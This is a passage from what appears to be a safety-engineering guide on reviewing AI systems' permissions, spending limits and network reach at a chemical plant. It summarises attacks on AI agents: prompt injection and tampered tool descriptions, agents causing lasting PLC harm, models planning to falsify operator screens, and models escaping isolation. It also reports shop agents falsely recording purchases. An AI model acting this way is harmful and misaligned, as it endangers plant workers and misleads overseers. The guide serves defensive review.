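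One experiment varied how much information agents had about the process. It used two of the PLCs and three of the processes, with 90 runs in each condition. With basic information, agents achieved the lasting effect in 38 of the 86 runs in which they made a process-linked write (44.2%). With more detailed readings, they did so in 57 of 89 such runs (64.0%). The difference is probably not due to chance, although runs with the same model and equipment are not fully independent. Adding read access to an AI system that already has write access may therefore increase the harm it can do.

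PLCBench measures what harm agents can do through a network path to a PLC when they are told to cause it and no operators are there to intervene, so the 31.3% is not an accident rate. As with the prompt-injection results, a LOPA would also need the frequency of attempts and the chance that people or independent safeguards stop one. The result does give reviewers grounds to reject the assumption that an agent would need inside knowledge of a plant's controllers to do damage.

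## What the system can execute and spend

An AI system with no tool for writing setpoints can still affect the reactor if it can run programs or place orders. A program can send the PLC the same command a setpoint tool would send, and an order can bring the wrong part into the plant weeks later.

### Fixed tools and code

A fixed tool performs one kind of action with a few inputs. If the example plant gives its AI system a tool that accepts whole-number setpoints from 75 to 82°C, the system can send eight different commands, and the HAZOP team can consider every one. With a tool that runs code, the model writes a program and the computer executes it. The team cannot list every command, because the program can do whatever the account and the computer allow, such as deleting files, installing software or opening a connection to a PLC. The possible actions also change whenever someone installs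 a program on the computer or gives the account access to another folder, even if nobody changes the AI system.

Code is also harder to check. A clamp only has to compare 95°C with a limit of 82°C, but a checker has to predict what a 200-line script will do on the computer that runs it. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *RATION*, a paper on limiting what AI agents do, that a general tool for free-form commands gives their system less to check.

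Engineers have good reasons to want the system to run scripts, for example to analyse a year of temperatures in a way that no fixed tool can. These scripts can run on an isolated computer that has a copy of the data but no control software, stored passwords or connection to the plant. A faulty script could still give an engineer a wrong answer, but it couldn't send a command to the plant.

Some industrial designs don't give the model this freedom. Fu and Gabriel's team no longer lets the model in GE Vernova's assistant plan its own searches. Fixed software runs them, while the model helps interpret questions and explains the results. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar division for control, in which the model never has authority to execute anything, a validator checks each proposal, and an engineered fallback takes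 over if the validator rejects it.

### An assistant on an engineer's laptop

Engineers typically program PLCs with software on an ordinary Windows PC, according to *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026). Suppose a control engineer at the example plant installs an AI assistant on her laptop to help with reports, and the assistant can run code. It runs under her account with her permissions, so it can open the reactor's control program, edit it and, if the laptop has a network path to the PLC, load the new version. If she installed it without approval, it would be missing from the plant's list of AI systems, and the HAZOP team would not know to ask about it.

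*Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*, an opinion article, calls this shadow AI access and adds that AI features can arrive inside office software the company has already approved. It gives two invented examples. In one, an engineer asks an agent to make his laptop faster, and the agent deletes large, apparently unused files from a shared drive. The files were production records that the plant needed for investigations. In the other, a technician loses a remote connection after a software update. She removes the update on an agent's advice, which restores the connection but also brings back a serious security flaw.

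The two cases need different remedies. An account without permission to delete shared files would have saved the production records, but it would not have helped the technician, because she removed the update herself. Her case calls for a plant rule requiring someone to find out what an update fixes before anyone removes it.

The article has no data on how often such incidents occur. A ban on unapproved assistants would probably be hard to enforce, because engineers install them to save time. The plant could allow only listed programs to run on computers that hold control software, and offer an approved assistant on a separate machine. A reviewer should also ask for a list of the software on each engineering computer.

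### Inherited and separate identities

The plant can give an approved assistant its own identity instead of letting it use the engineer's account.

| | Engineer's account | Separate, short-lived identity |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | Everything the engineer can do | Read the reactor's control program |
| How long access lasts | As long as she stays logged in | 30 minutes |
| Whose name is in the log | The engineer's | The assistant's, with hers as the person who asked |
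| How to stop it | Disable her account, which locks her out too | Cancel the assistant's credential |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and credentials that expire when its job is complete. They also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent not on it. The registry would not block an unapproved assistant on the engineer's laptop, because the control software would detect only her login.

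Banks have a similar problem. Several large US banks are restricting AI assistants that seem to do more in customers' accounts than the customers asked, according to an Axios report summarised in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*. Some customers share their login details with the assistants. Neither report establishes any financial losses.

A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but 30 minutes is plenty of time to rewrite a PLC's program. The credential therefore also has to limit what its holder can do.

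An attacker can also misuse an agent that has its own identity. In the agencies' hypothetical confused-deputy case, an attacker gains a purchasing agent's authority through a compromised tool. The company checked the agent's permissions only when it installed the agent, and other agents have come to rely on its output. The finance system receives the attacker's requests from a trusted identity, so they trigger no alert and the logs look normal. The agencies recommend checking authorisation at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date by the time an attacker exploits it.

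### Checking every call

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a system that makes such a check whenever an agent calls a tool. The infrastructure is a large cloud provider's computer network, which spans hundreds of data centres. The system first confirms the identities of the agent and the person it is acting for. The call must then pass five layers, any of which can block it.

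| Layer | Example from the cloud network | Possible rule on the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The identity must belong to a security group | The AI system must be on the plant's register |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the route to devices | It may use the setpoint tool but not the PLC programming software |
| Function | It may read device information but not update settings | It may propose a setpoint but not change the permitted range |
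| Parameter | It may not enter an environment whose name begins with "prod" | It may enter only 75 to 82°C, and only for this reactor |
| Context | It may act only during an incident, on at most 10 devices | It may act only while a batch is running, at most three times an hour |

An action is allowed only if the person and the agent are both permitted to take it and the current situation allows it. The engineer may rewrite the reactor PLC's program, but an assistant with read-only permission could not do so for her. If a junior technician used an assistant with wider permissions, the technician's own limits would apply.

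The agents cannot write to the network's devices or its core services. When an agent finds a problem that needs a change, it passes the job to a playbook, a fixed sequence of steps that people have reviewed and tested. The riskiest changes need approval from several people, and agents are not allowed to request it. Under the same rule at the example plant, an AI system could report that a trip setting looked wrong, but an engineer would have to open the request to change it. This would slow some useful changes, but approvers would not have to review a stream of plausible requests written by the system.

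Malik and colleagues report results from eight months of use.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent operations | 450 a day |
| Playbook runs | 1,474 |
| Unauthorised writes | 0 |
| Detected attempts to gain extra privileges | 47, all blocked |
| Legitimate operations refused by mistake | 0.3% |
| Average time for a check | 3.2 milliseconds |

The checks are fast enough for a system that changes a setpoint every few minutes. If the AI system proposed 100 setpoints a day, a 0.3% rate of mistaken refusals would block about two legitimate proposals a week. In the cloud network, the agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because they hallucinated abilities. But most refusals came from the parameter layer, so a plant that controlled only which tools an agent could open would allow many of the requests that this system refused.

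The count of zero unauthorised writes is weaker evidence than it looks. The agents had no write access to the most important services, and a write that was permitted but wrong would not count as unauthorised. Even if all 47 blocked attempts were independent, the system could still let through up to 6% of attempts, at 95% confidence. Any attempts that succeeded unnoticed would be missing from the count. These results could not justify a probability of failure of 0.01 in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA).

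Malik and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has practical limits. The person the agent acts for must have an active session, which is awkward when a fault occurs at night. The parameter rules match patterns in text, so they could confirm that a setpoint lies between 75 and 82°C but not that cooling water is flowing. The plant would still need the process-state checks in NAMUR's scheme. The system does not fully solve the problem of one agent acting on another's output either.

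### Purchases that affect the reactor

Companies usually treat purchasing limits as financial controls. In a plant, a purchase order can also weaken a protection layer or start an accident sequence. The table uses the earlier reactor calculations to examine three invented orders.

| Order | How it reaches the process | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A relief valve with too high an opening pressure | A technician fits it at the next shutdown | The valve's probability of failure rises from 0.01 to nearly 1, so a burst vessel becomes almost 100 times as frequent |
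| A cheaper contract that tests the trip every two years | The yearly test does not take place | The accident frequency doubles, as with the postponed test |
| An electricity contract that lets the supplier interrupt the power | The cooling pump stops | Cooling failures rise from 0.1 to 0.3 a year, which triples the frequency of accidents they cause |

The last row assumes four interruptions a year, with the backup supply failing to keep the pump running in one out of 20. That adds 0.2 cooling failures a year. An AI system that trades energy could make such a contract look attractive by counting the discount but not the added cooling failures.

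The price of an order is a poor guide to its hazard, since a cheap valve can do more damage than an expensive computer. The plant can require an engineer's approval for any order that affects cooling or a protection layer, whatever it costs, and have someone else check delivered parts against the specification. A spending limit can also create a hazard, for example by blocking an urgent replacement for the trip's sensor, so someone on each shift needs authority to override the limit.

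### Forty orders under the limit

Suppose the AI system may place orders of up to $5,000 without approval. It might order the same pump seal repeatedly because it loses its record of each purchase, or because a supplier's hidden text prompts it to keep buying. Forty orders could commit the plant to as much as $200,000, even though each was within the limit. With an additional limit of $20,000 a month, the purchasing software would refuse the fifth $5,000 order in a month.

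The purchasing software has to enforce the $20,000 limit. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) tested coding agents with budgets in tokens, the small units of text that models process and customers pay for. Enforcing a cap reduced the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the share of tasks solved fell by 20 percentage points. When a cap was in force, telling the agent its budget had no more effect than adding an uninformative sentence. The study measured token use, not purchases, but its result is a reason not to rely on the prompt to limit spending.

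*Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a monitor outside the agent that adds up the agent's resource use and stops the agent at a threshold. The number of tokens a model call used is available only after the call finishes, so a single call can overshoot the limit. A fixed-price purchase is easier to control because the software can check the cost before committing. The final cost of an energy trade may not be known in advance, so the plant would have to count the largest amount it could owe toward the limit.

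### RATION and its tests

Du and colleagues' system, RATION, limits both single actions and totals. Before a task starts, a language model extracts limits from the user's request, such as an approved e-mail recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a maximum of three e-mails. It also assigns the task to a category with a list of permitted tools. Each category has thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact an outside party, and the tokens used. By default, each threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless past runs.

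An ordinary program called the Risk Monitor then checks every call and keeps running totals. It blocks any call that breaks a limit set in the request or uses a tool that isn't on the list. When a call exceeds only a threshold based on past runs, the monitor holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. If the threshold for purchases were 10 orders, the agent would have to reconsider before the 11th, 16th, 23rd and 34th, but it could place all 40 by confirming its decision each time. The plant would therefore need to state its $20,000 limit explicitly.

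Du and colleagues tested RATION on four sets of simulated tasks in which attackers planted instructions in material the agent read. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the DTap tasks and the older GPT-4.1 for the others. Each cell shows the figure without a defence, then the figure with RATION.

| Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
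| DTap | 38.7% / 16.5% | 65.7% / 69.1% | 80.7% / 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 1.4% | 55.1% / 57.3% | 68.3% / 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 0.0% | 58.2% / 76.9% | 86.0% / 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 0.0% | 47.5% / 59.0% | 77.8% / 80.0% |

RATION greatly reduced successful attacks with little loss of useful work, but about one attack in six still succeeded on DTap, the hardest test. A simpler defence that removed tools lowered the success rate there to 11.2%, but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. Du and colleagues consider this a poor trade-off. A plant might accept it for orders that affect protection layers, because if the system refuses one, usually the only consequence is that a person has to place it.

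A further experiment added the controls one at a time, which helps separate the effect of limits on totals.

| Controls in force | Successful attacks, AgentDyn | Successful attacks, DTap telecom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Limits on single actions from the request | 22.4% | 17.2% |
| Also limits on totals from the request | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Also the list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 6.4% |
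| Also thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 6.4% |

Limits on single actions accounted for most of the reduction in attacks in both tests. Explicit limits on totals more than halved the remaining attacks on AgentDyn but made a smaller difference on the telecom tasks, where the thresholds from past runs prevented no further attacks. The value of a limit on totals depends on whether the harm builds up over many actions, as it does with the forty orders, and such a limit would not catch a single wrongly specified relief valve.

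Attackers who knew how RATION worked raised their success rate on the telecom tasks from 6.4% to as much as 15.7%. In the two strongest attacks, every success came from altering the descriptions of the agent's tools. When the researchers restored trusted descriptions before each run, the rate fell to 1.2%. In one case, a false description made the agent report a bill of $75.89 as $80. RATION did not prevent this because it checks the agent's tool calls but not its answers. A false stock count could get into a report at the plant in the same way.

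RATION's totals also cover only one task, so they would restart with each order if the AI system placed its forty orders as separate tasks. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, keeps rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals instead. It also checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step. Otherwise, if the plant had $2,000 left for the month and two $2,000 orders arrived together, both could pass before the software recorded either.

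Extra rules can widen an agent's authority. *AESP* approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so an emergency policy with a higher limit could allow an order that the everyday policy would block. A person has to authorise any change that broadens the agent's permissions. When one agent delegates work to another, *Concordat* (2026) deducts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so that they cannot both spend the same money. An early version of its software accepted negative amounts, which let an agent increase its own budget by delegating. The developers fixed the error, but it shows why it is worth testing a spending limit with unusual inputs before relying on it.

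A spending limit does not limit physical harm. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), written about military agents, proposes a running total of irreversible consequences. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1, and the agent must stop for human authorisation when the total reaches a set limit. The example plant could score each postponed inspection at 0.25 and set the limit at 1, so the agent would need approval after four postponements. Simple addition ignores which postponements are combined, although postponing tests of both the trip and the relief valve is worse than postponing two tests of the same pump.

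### Agents that have handled money

The clearest public evidence on agents with real budgets comes from shops. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Brooks (2026) reports in *The barista is human* that Mona arranged the electricity contract and permits, hired staff and ordered stock. By 11 May the café had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, though much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs.

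Some of Mona's mistakes would matter in a plant. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. It also missed bakeries' deadlines, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs thinks the ordering problems arose because older purchases dropped out of the text the model could consider at one time. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove. The equivalent mistake on the reactor would be ordering a spare part that does not fit.

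Another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, bought supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo refused a request backed by a forged letter. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event. If an AI system at the plant wrongly recorded a replacement trip sensor as ordered, staff might not notice until the old one failed its test.

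The agents have also had mixed financial results. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that an Andon Labs shop in San Francisco had just over $60,000 left of $100,000 after five months, with about $20,000 in revenue and a similar amount in AI costs. The company had to step in several times because the agent did not reliably follow employment law. In November, Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported that the café's token costs matched or exceeded its revenue on many days. The first agent at an earlier shop in Anthropic's office lost money, and staff talked it into selling goods at a loss. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that newer models and tools made the shop profitable, although people could still manipulate the agent.

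These cases show that agents with real money can duplicate orders, miss deadlines, buy unsuitable goods and keep false records. The cases are not enough to estimate a plant's error rate, because there were few shops, one company ran or helped to run all of them, and reporters tend to choose the strangest purchases. Nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager for comparison. Many plants also have approved supplier lists, engineering specifications and inspections of delivered goods, which would catch some of these errors. Those checks would not catch an order that the agent never placed, so the plant should compare the agent's purchase records with the suppliers' confirmations.

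## Network connections and the reach they add

An AI system with permission to control the reactor can affect it only if a connection carries the system's commands there. An unplanned connection can also let the system reach equipment that nobody intended it to reach. The reviewer therefore has to list connections as carefully as permissions, and then work out what equipment the system can reach by combining them.

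### Five properties of a connection

The table describes one connection at the example plant, which lets the AI system read past temperatures from a copy of the historian.

| Property | What the reviewer asks | Answer for this connection |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Which two systems does it join? | The historian copy and the AI system's server |
| Direction | Which end opens it, and which way can data flow? | The AI system's server opens it; queries go one way and readings the other |
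| Protocol | What kinds of message can it carry? | Database queries, but no commands to equipment |
| Persistence | When is it open? | All the time |
| Authentication | How does each end confirm who the other is? | Each has a certificate |

The direction of a connection is easy to misjudge because the end that opens it may not be the end that sends the important data. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, recommends that systems inside the plant open every connection, which leaves no open ports at the plant's boundary for outsiders to try. But a program in the control network might contact a vendor's cloud service every five minutes to ask for the next setpoint. Although the plant opens this connection, the reply is a command from outside, which a reviewer who recorded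 only "outbound" would miss.

A connection opened for reading may also carry commands, as in PLCBench, unless something filters the traffic. Some firewalls can inspect each message and let through only read requests. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, and an attacker who took over the firewall could then read or alter the messages.

A vendor who services the AI system for two hours a month can use a link that is opened on request. Compared with a permanent link, this cuts the time the link is open from 8,760 hours a year to 24, but it does not limit what someone could do during those hours.

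Authentication identifies the system at the other end of a link, even if that system is only forwarding another system's message. If the AI system sends a value to the PLC through a gateway, the PLC receives it under the gateway's login.

### Five kinds of link

| Link | What it permits | What happens on the reactor when it drops |
|---|---|---|
| None | Files that people carry in or out | Nothing changes |
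| One-way export | Readings leave the plant, and no message returns | Control continues, but the AI system has only old readings |
| Brokered exchange | Queries and requests that an intermediary checks and passes on | The PLC keeps the last setpoint it accepted |
| Two-way link | Any command that the protocol and the account allow | The AI system may leave a change half finished |
| Vendor cloud link | Whatever the link carries, with the vendor's staff and systems at the other end | The AI system may stop, possibly at all of the vendor's customers at once |

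A plant with no network connection still exchanges files. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2010 case of Stuxnet, malware that reached isolated systems on removable media. A recipe proposed by the AI system needs the same checks whether it arrives by network or an engineer carries it to the control room on a memory stick.

To export data one way, NCSC recommends copying the historian to a second historian in a demilitarised zone (DMZ), a separate network segment between the plant and the outside, where office systems can query the copy. CISA similarly encourages plants to push data out, so that the AI system needs no lasting access to the plant's network. Software rules can enforce the one-way flow, but someone can change them by mistake. A data diode is hardware that can pass data only one way, so a wrong setting cannot reopen the return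 path.

A diode helps only if it points out of the plant. One that pointed into the plant would let the AI system send setpoints without receiving any information about their effects. Two diodes, one in each direction, make a two-way link. NCSC advises against this arrangement when it relies on software inside the plant to process untrusted incoming data.

In a brokered exchange, the AI system connects to a broker in the DMZ, and the broker makes its own connection to the plant. The broker can compare every message with a fixed format. At the example plant, it might accept a reactor's name followed by a whole number from 75 to 82, and reject everything else. NCSC adds that a value can be hidden inside encoded text, so the broker should decode the text before checking it. The broker could also run the checks in NAMUR's verification scheme. The broker has to be kept up to date, though, because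 an attacker who controlled it could approve their own messages.

A direct two-way link is faster and simpler, but it removes that intermediate check. Without NAMUR's all-or-nothing rule, a dropped link could also leave the reactor with more feed but not the extra cooling. NCSC advises against giving monitoring, analytics and business systems direct control of plant equipment, which rules out a two-way link for most of the AI systems plants use today.

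A cloud link to a vendor makes the plant depend on the internet and on another company. CISA says some industrial devices with built-in AI may need internet access to work. It suggests asking vendors whether the product can run on site and whether the plant can switch off the AI features. It also wants every process that uses AI to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

Outages are more dangerous when they share a cause with the emergency. Suppose operators rely on a cloud service to warn them of cooling failures, and the service is available 99.9% of the time. If cooling fails once every ten years on average, and outages are unrelated to these failures, the two would coincide about once in 10,000 years. But a power cut that stops the cooling pump may also shut down the plant's internet router, and the operators would then get no warning that cooling had failed.

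### Zones and conduits

The standard way to draw these boundaries comes from IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. A zone is a group of assets with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled communication path between zones. Under IEC 62443-3-2, the part on risk assessment, the plant's owner chooses the system to review, divides it into zones and conduits, and sets a target security level for each. The levels run from 1, which protects against casual or accidental misuse, to 4, which protects against skilled attackers with extensive resources.

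The example plant might have five zones.

| Zone | Contents | Conduits |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The trip's sensor, logic and valve | Status out to supervision, nothing in |
| Control | PLCs for the feed and the cooling water | Readings out to supervision, commands in |
| Supervision | SCADA gateway, operator's screen, historian | One-way copy of the historian out to the DMZ |
| DMZ | Historian copy | Queries in from the office, readings out |
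| Office | Planning, purchasing, e-mail | Internet |

An AI system that reads suppliers' e-mails and also sends setpoints is hard to assign to a network zone. If it were in the office zone, it would need a command path into the plant, and if it were in the control zone, it would bring outsiders' text past every boundary. Either way, the system itself acts as a conduit between the two zones that the zone drawing doesn't show. The plant could split it into two unconnected systems. If the plant needs a single system, it could give that system its own zone, with a separate conduit for each purpose.

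The zones also show little about the traffic inside them. In an example from NCSC, a contractor who connects remotely to service one machine can reach every other device because the network is undivided. Finer divisions can limit a sensor to communicating with its own controller. The drawing of the zones can also omit connections, such as an unsecured radio link, or show a boundary that an outdated firewall may not enforce. NCSC recommends treating obsolete products as untrusted and not using them as security controls.

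### Drawing a reach graph

A zone drawing shows the traffic the plant allows between neighbouring zones. The reviewer can redraw the plant as a graph to find out what the AI system can affect several steps away. Each system or person is a node, and an arrow from X to Y means X can command Y or influence what Y does. When the AI system reads the historian, the arrow therefore runs from the historian to the AI system, even though the AI system sends the query.

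The reviewer then follows the arrows:

R₀ = the AI system

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus every node that an arrow from Rₖ leads to

The calculation ends when a step adds nothing new to the set. The final set is the AI system's actual reach, provided the graph includes every arrow.

Suppose staff at the example plant want a temperature forecast on the operator's screen. They let the AI system read the historian and write to the SCADA gateway, a computer that passes values between the screen, the historian and the PLCs. The gateway checks who is connecting but not which value they write. The graph has seven nodes.

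| From | To | What the arrow carries |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Gateway | Forecasts |
| Gateway | Operator, historian, feed PLC, cooling PLC | Displays, records and commands |
| Operator | Gateway | Setpoints |
| Historian | AI system | Past readings |
| Feed PLC | Gateway | Readings |
| Cooling PLC | Gateway | Readings |
| Trip | Gateway | Status |

The first step adds the gateway. The second adds the operator, the historian and both PLCs, and the third adds nothing. The trip stays out of reach because no arrow leads to it. The AI system was meant to influence only the operator, but one permitted write gave it a path to the feed and the cooling.

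A software error could cause an accident along this path without an attacker. If the error wrote a forecast of 105°C to the address that holds the setpoint, the gateway would pass it on as a valid command, and a PLC without a clamp would start heating the reactor. If this happened once in 20 years, it would add 0.05 initiating events a year to the control loop's 0.1. A burst vessel would become 1.5 times as frequent, which would put the reactor over its limit of 10⁻⁶ a year.

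The plant could change the design in several ways.

| Design | Reach without a person's involvement | Further reach through the operator |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Gateway, historian, both PLCs | None |
| The gateway accepts only forecasts from the AI system | Gateway and historian, while the check works | Both PLCs |
| The forecast appears on a separate screen | None | Gateway, historian, both PLCs |
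| No forecast | None | None |

The AI system can reach the same nodes in each of the first three designs, but the designs differ greatly in how dangerous they are. So besides listing the reachable nodes, the reviewer should label each arrow with what it can carry and mark the paths that run through a person. Those paths count as protected only if the person has the time and information to reject a bad forecast.

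Software that trusts an AI system's output also needs an arrow. Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, argues in a commentary for SC Media that the boundary around an agent has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on its output. His company's researchers presented seven cases in which coding agents got around their restrictions through trusted software outside the restricted area. Karliner sells protection against such problems, but the gateway shows that they can also occur in a plant where no AI agent writes code.

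### The Booz Allen test

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US consulting firm, found a similar gateway when it tested AI models on industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a SCADA platform and a robotic arm arranged in zones. The firm set eight attack objectives, and the models met all of them. In one run, a model started operating in the control zone just over 16 minutes after breaking through the perimeter.

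One SCADA gateway had live sessions open to 14 devices, including every programmable controller that the model had identified. The sessions were authenticated, so whoever controlled the gateway could reach all 14 devices. A reach graph shows this as one node with 14 arrows leaving it. A reviewer who assessed the connections separately might find each one acceptable and miss their combined reach.

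The model also wrote that it could send commands to the controllers and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that this was the model's inference and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived by false measurements. But an operator whose screen showed a steady 80°C while the reactor heated up would have no reason to intervene, so the plant needs at least one temperature display that does not depend on the gateway.

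Firewalls, network segmentation and security software on individual computers slowed the models or flagged their activity. One controller rejected a stop command at first, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. But the models often found another method or route, and they relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Changing the passwords and requiring authentication for commands would have removed some of the easiest paths.

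Eight successes out of eight in Booz Allen's test do not show how often an attack on a plant's own network would succeed. People approved every exploit and every action with a physical effect, and the firm did not name the two leading models it used, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek report on the study. Booz Allen chose the objectives and built the environment, and nobody has independently repeated the test. The firm also sells security for operational technology, and its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises more than 500 assessments.

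The gateway finding is stronger evidence because it concerns the network and does not depend on which model found it. An engineer could have listed the same 14 sessions before the test. The run's speed is also a concern. It took 16 minutes, less than the 20 minutes analysts usually allow for responding to an alarm, and would fit easily into a vendor's two-hour service session.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Help Net Security describes an intrusion into Mexican government networks in which commercial AI tools identified a water-sector management interface as a possible route to control equipment. Dragos, which reported the case, found no evidence that the attacker reached that equipment.

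Someone who reaches a controller may still not know how to cause damage with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder at an Israeli food producer who forced open two kinds of valve in a refrigeration system. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The article argues that sending such a command is easy, but working out which valve positions will wreck a compressor takes engineering knowledge that most attackers lack. That lack of knowledge protects a plant less well against its own AI system, which may have the control logic and the HAZOP report among its documents. In PLCBench, too, agents with write access did lasting harm more often when they had more detailed process readings.

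### Hazards that come from combinations

Read access to the HAZOP report and a path to the gateway might each pass a review, but together they give the AI system the knowledge and the means to cause a runaway. Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one agent at the example plant writes notes on the condition of the trip's sensor, and another reads the notes and approves requests to postpone the sensor's calibration. Neither can postpone the calibration alone, but if the first agent requests a postponement and wrongly records the sensor as healthy, the second may approve the request.

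*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) describes a way to search for such combinations. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do itself plus everything the agents it can reach may do. This is deliberately a worst case, since influencing an agent does not guarantee control over it. Parisel then looks for three patterns.

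| Pattern | Condition | On the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation composition | An agent influences another agent and can also approve its access | One agent writes another's task list and approves its access to the PLC programming software |
| Decision manipulation | An agent influences whoever approves its access | The sensor notes and the postponed calibration |
| Cross-domain exposure | Influence connects two areas that should stay separate | An agent that reads suppliers' e-mails can message the agent that sends setpoints |

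Checking each account separately would miss all three. The confused deputy is a related problem, in which an attacker borrows one agent's authority.

The method also measures how far apart two permissions are in the company's hierarchy:

distance = weight × 2^(−(2D + 1))

D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both resources, where the whole company has depth 0. The weight rises from 1 to 2 as the resources become more sensitive. In the paper's invented company, no agent may have effective autonomy over two permissions that are more than 0.5 apart.

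This distance works badly for physical hazards. Suppose the example company divides into an office and a plant, and the plant into control and safety. The results below use a weight of 1.75, which the paper gives to several sensitive resources.

| Two permissions held by one agent | D | Distance | Within the limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read purchasing records and write the feed setpoint | 0 | 0.875 | No |
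| Write the feed setpoint and write the trip setting | 1 | 0.219 | Yes |
| Write the feed setpoint and command the cooling | 2 | 0.055 | Yes |
| Read the trip setting and write the trip setting | Same resource | 0 | Yes |

An agent that could overheat the reactor and disable its trip would pass, even though one that read invoices and adjusted the feed would fail. Parisel acknowledges that the model leaves out physical safety, timing and the severity of each operation. The company could catch some dangerous pairs by declaring control and safety areas that must stay separate, but that check detects influence between different agents, so it would not flag a single agent with both permissions.

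The paper's example also excludes arrows with a span below 0.21875, which would remove the link between two agents that work only on feed and cooling. A plant would do better to keep every arrow by setting this threshold to zero, and to judge each combination by what it could do to the process.

Parisel assumes that direct communication between agents always allows influence in both directions. This is sensible for ordinary requests and replies. For example, if the agent that sends setpoints asks an office agent to summarise a supplier's data sheet, the summary may contain instructions that the supplier planted. The office agent can then influence the agent that gave it the task, even though it never starts a conversation.

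The assumption of two-way influence fails if a data diode connects the two agents. An agent in the control zone might send alarm summaries through a diode to an office agent, which could not reply. Parisel's rule would still add an arrow back to the control zone and count the setpoint permission as part of the office agent's effective autonomy. The reviewer can still assume two-way influence by default, because a missing arrow could hide an accident path, which is worse than spending some time on a false one. The reviewer can delete the return arrow after confirming that hardware blocks the return path and that no other route, such as a daily schedule sent back by e-mail, replaces it.

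For shared files and devices, Parisel draws an arrow only from the writer to the reader, which can miss influence in the other direction. An agent that polls an old PLC too often can slow the PLC's control program without writing anything. A plant's graph therefore needs an arrow from the AI system to any controller that it reads directly.

### Testing the isolation

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's models got past their isolation from the internet in July 2026, so a plant should test its own isolation before relying on it. The example plant could run these tests on a copy of the control network, or on the real network while the reactor is empty.

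| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send a harmless write from the AI system's account to each PLC and to the trip | Every write fails, and someone receives an alert |
| Try to reach the internet from the AI system's server | The attempt fails |
| Search the plant's public internet addresses for exposed equipment | Nothing appears |
| Disconnect each link in turn | The control loop continues, and the operator's screen marks the forecast as unavailable |
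| Cancel the AI system's credentials while it is connected | Its access ends at once, without waiting for the next login |

The internet search should cover all the plant's addresses, including those thought to be unused, because NCSC warns that attackers can use the same search tools. Karliner recommends also testing what an agent does when something blocks its task or a tool fails. An agent that then looks for another route will test boundaries it never reaches in normal work.

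The plant also needs a plan for cutting links in an emergency, and its options depend on how it built the network. If nothing divides the network, the only option may be to disconnect the whole site. With separate, controlled connections, the plant can cut off a vendor that has had a break-in and keep the others connected. If a data diode carries readings out, the plant may be able to leave it running while closing every other link, so engineers elsewhere can still follow the batch.

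Disconnecting can also cause problems. If the reactor's recipes are stored in the office zone, the operators need a local copy to finish a batch safely. If the vendor normally repairs the AI system remotely, the contract should require the vendor to send someone to the site when remote access is cut off. NCSC recommends rehearsing the plan regularly, which would reveal such dependencies before an emergency.

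A failed test write shows only that one route was closed that day. The plant should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, its tools, its permissions or the network. Until a boundary has passed the tests, the reviewer should draw an arrow across it to show that the AI system may be able to cross it.

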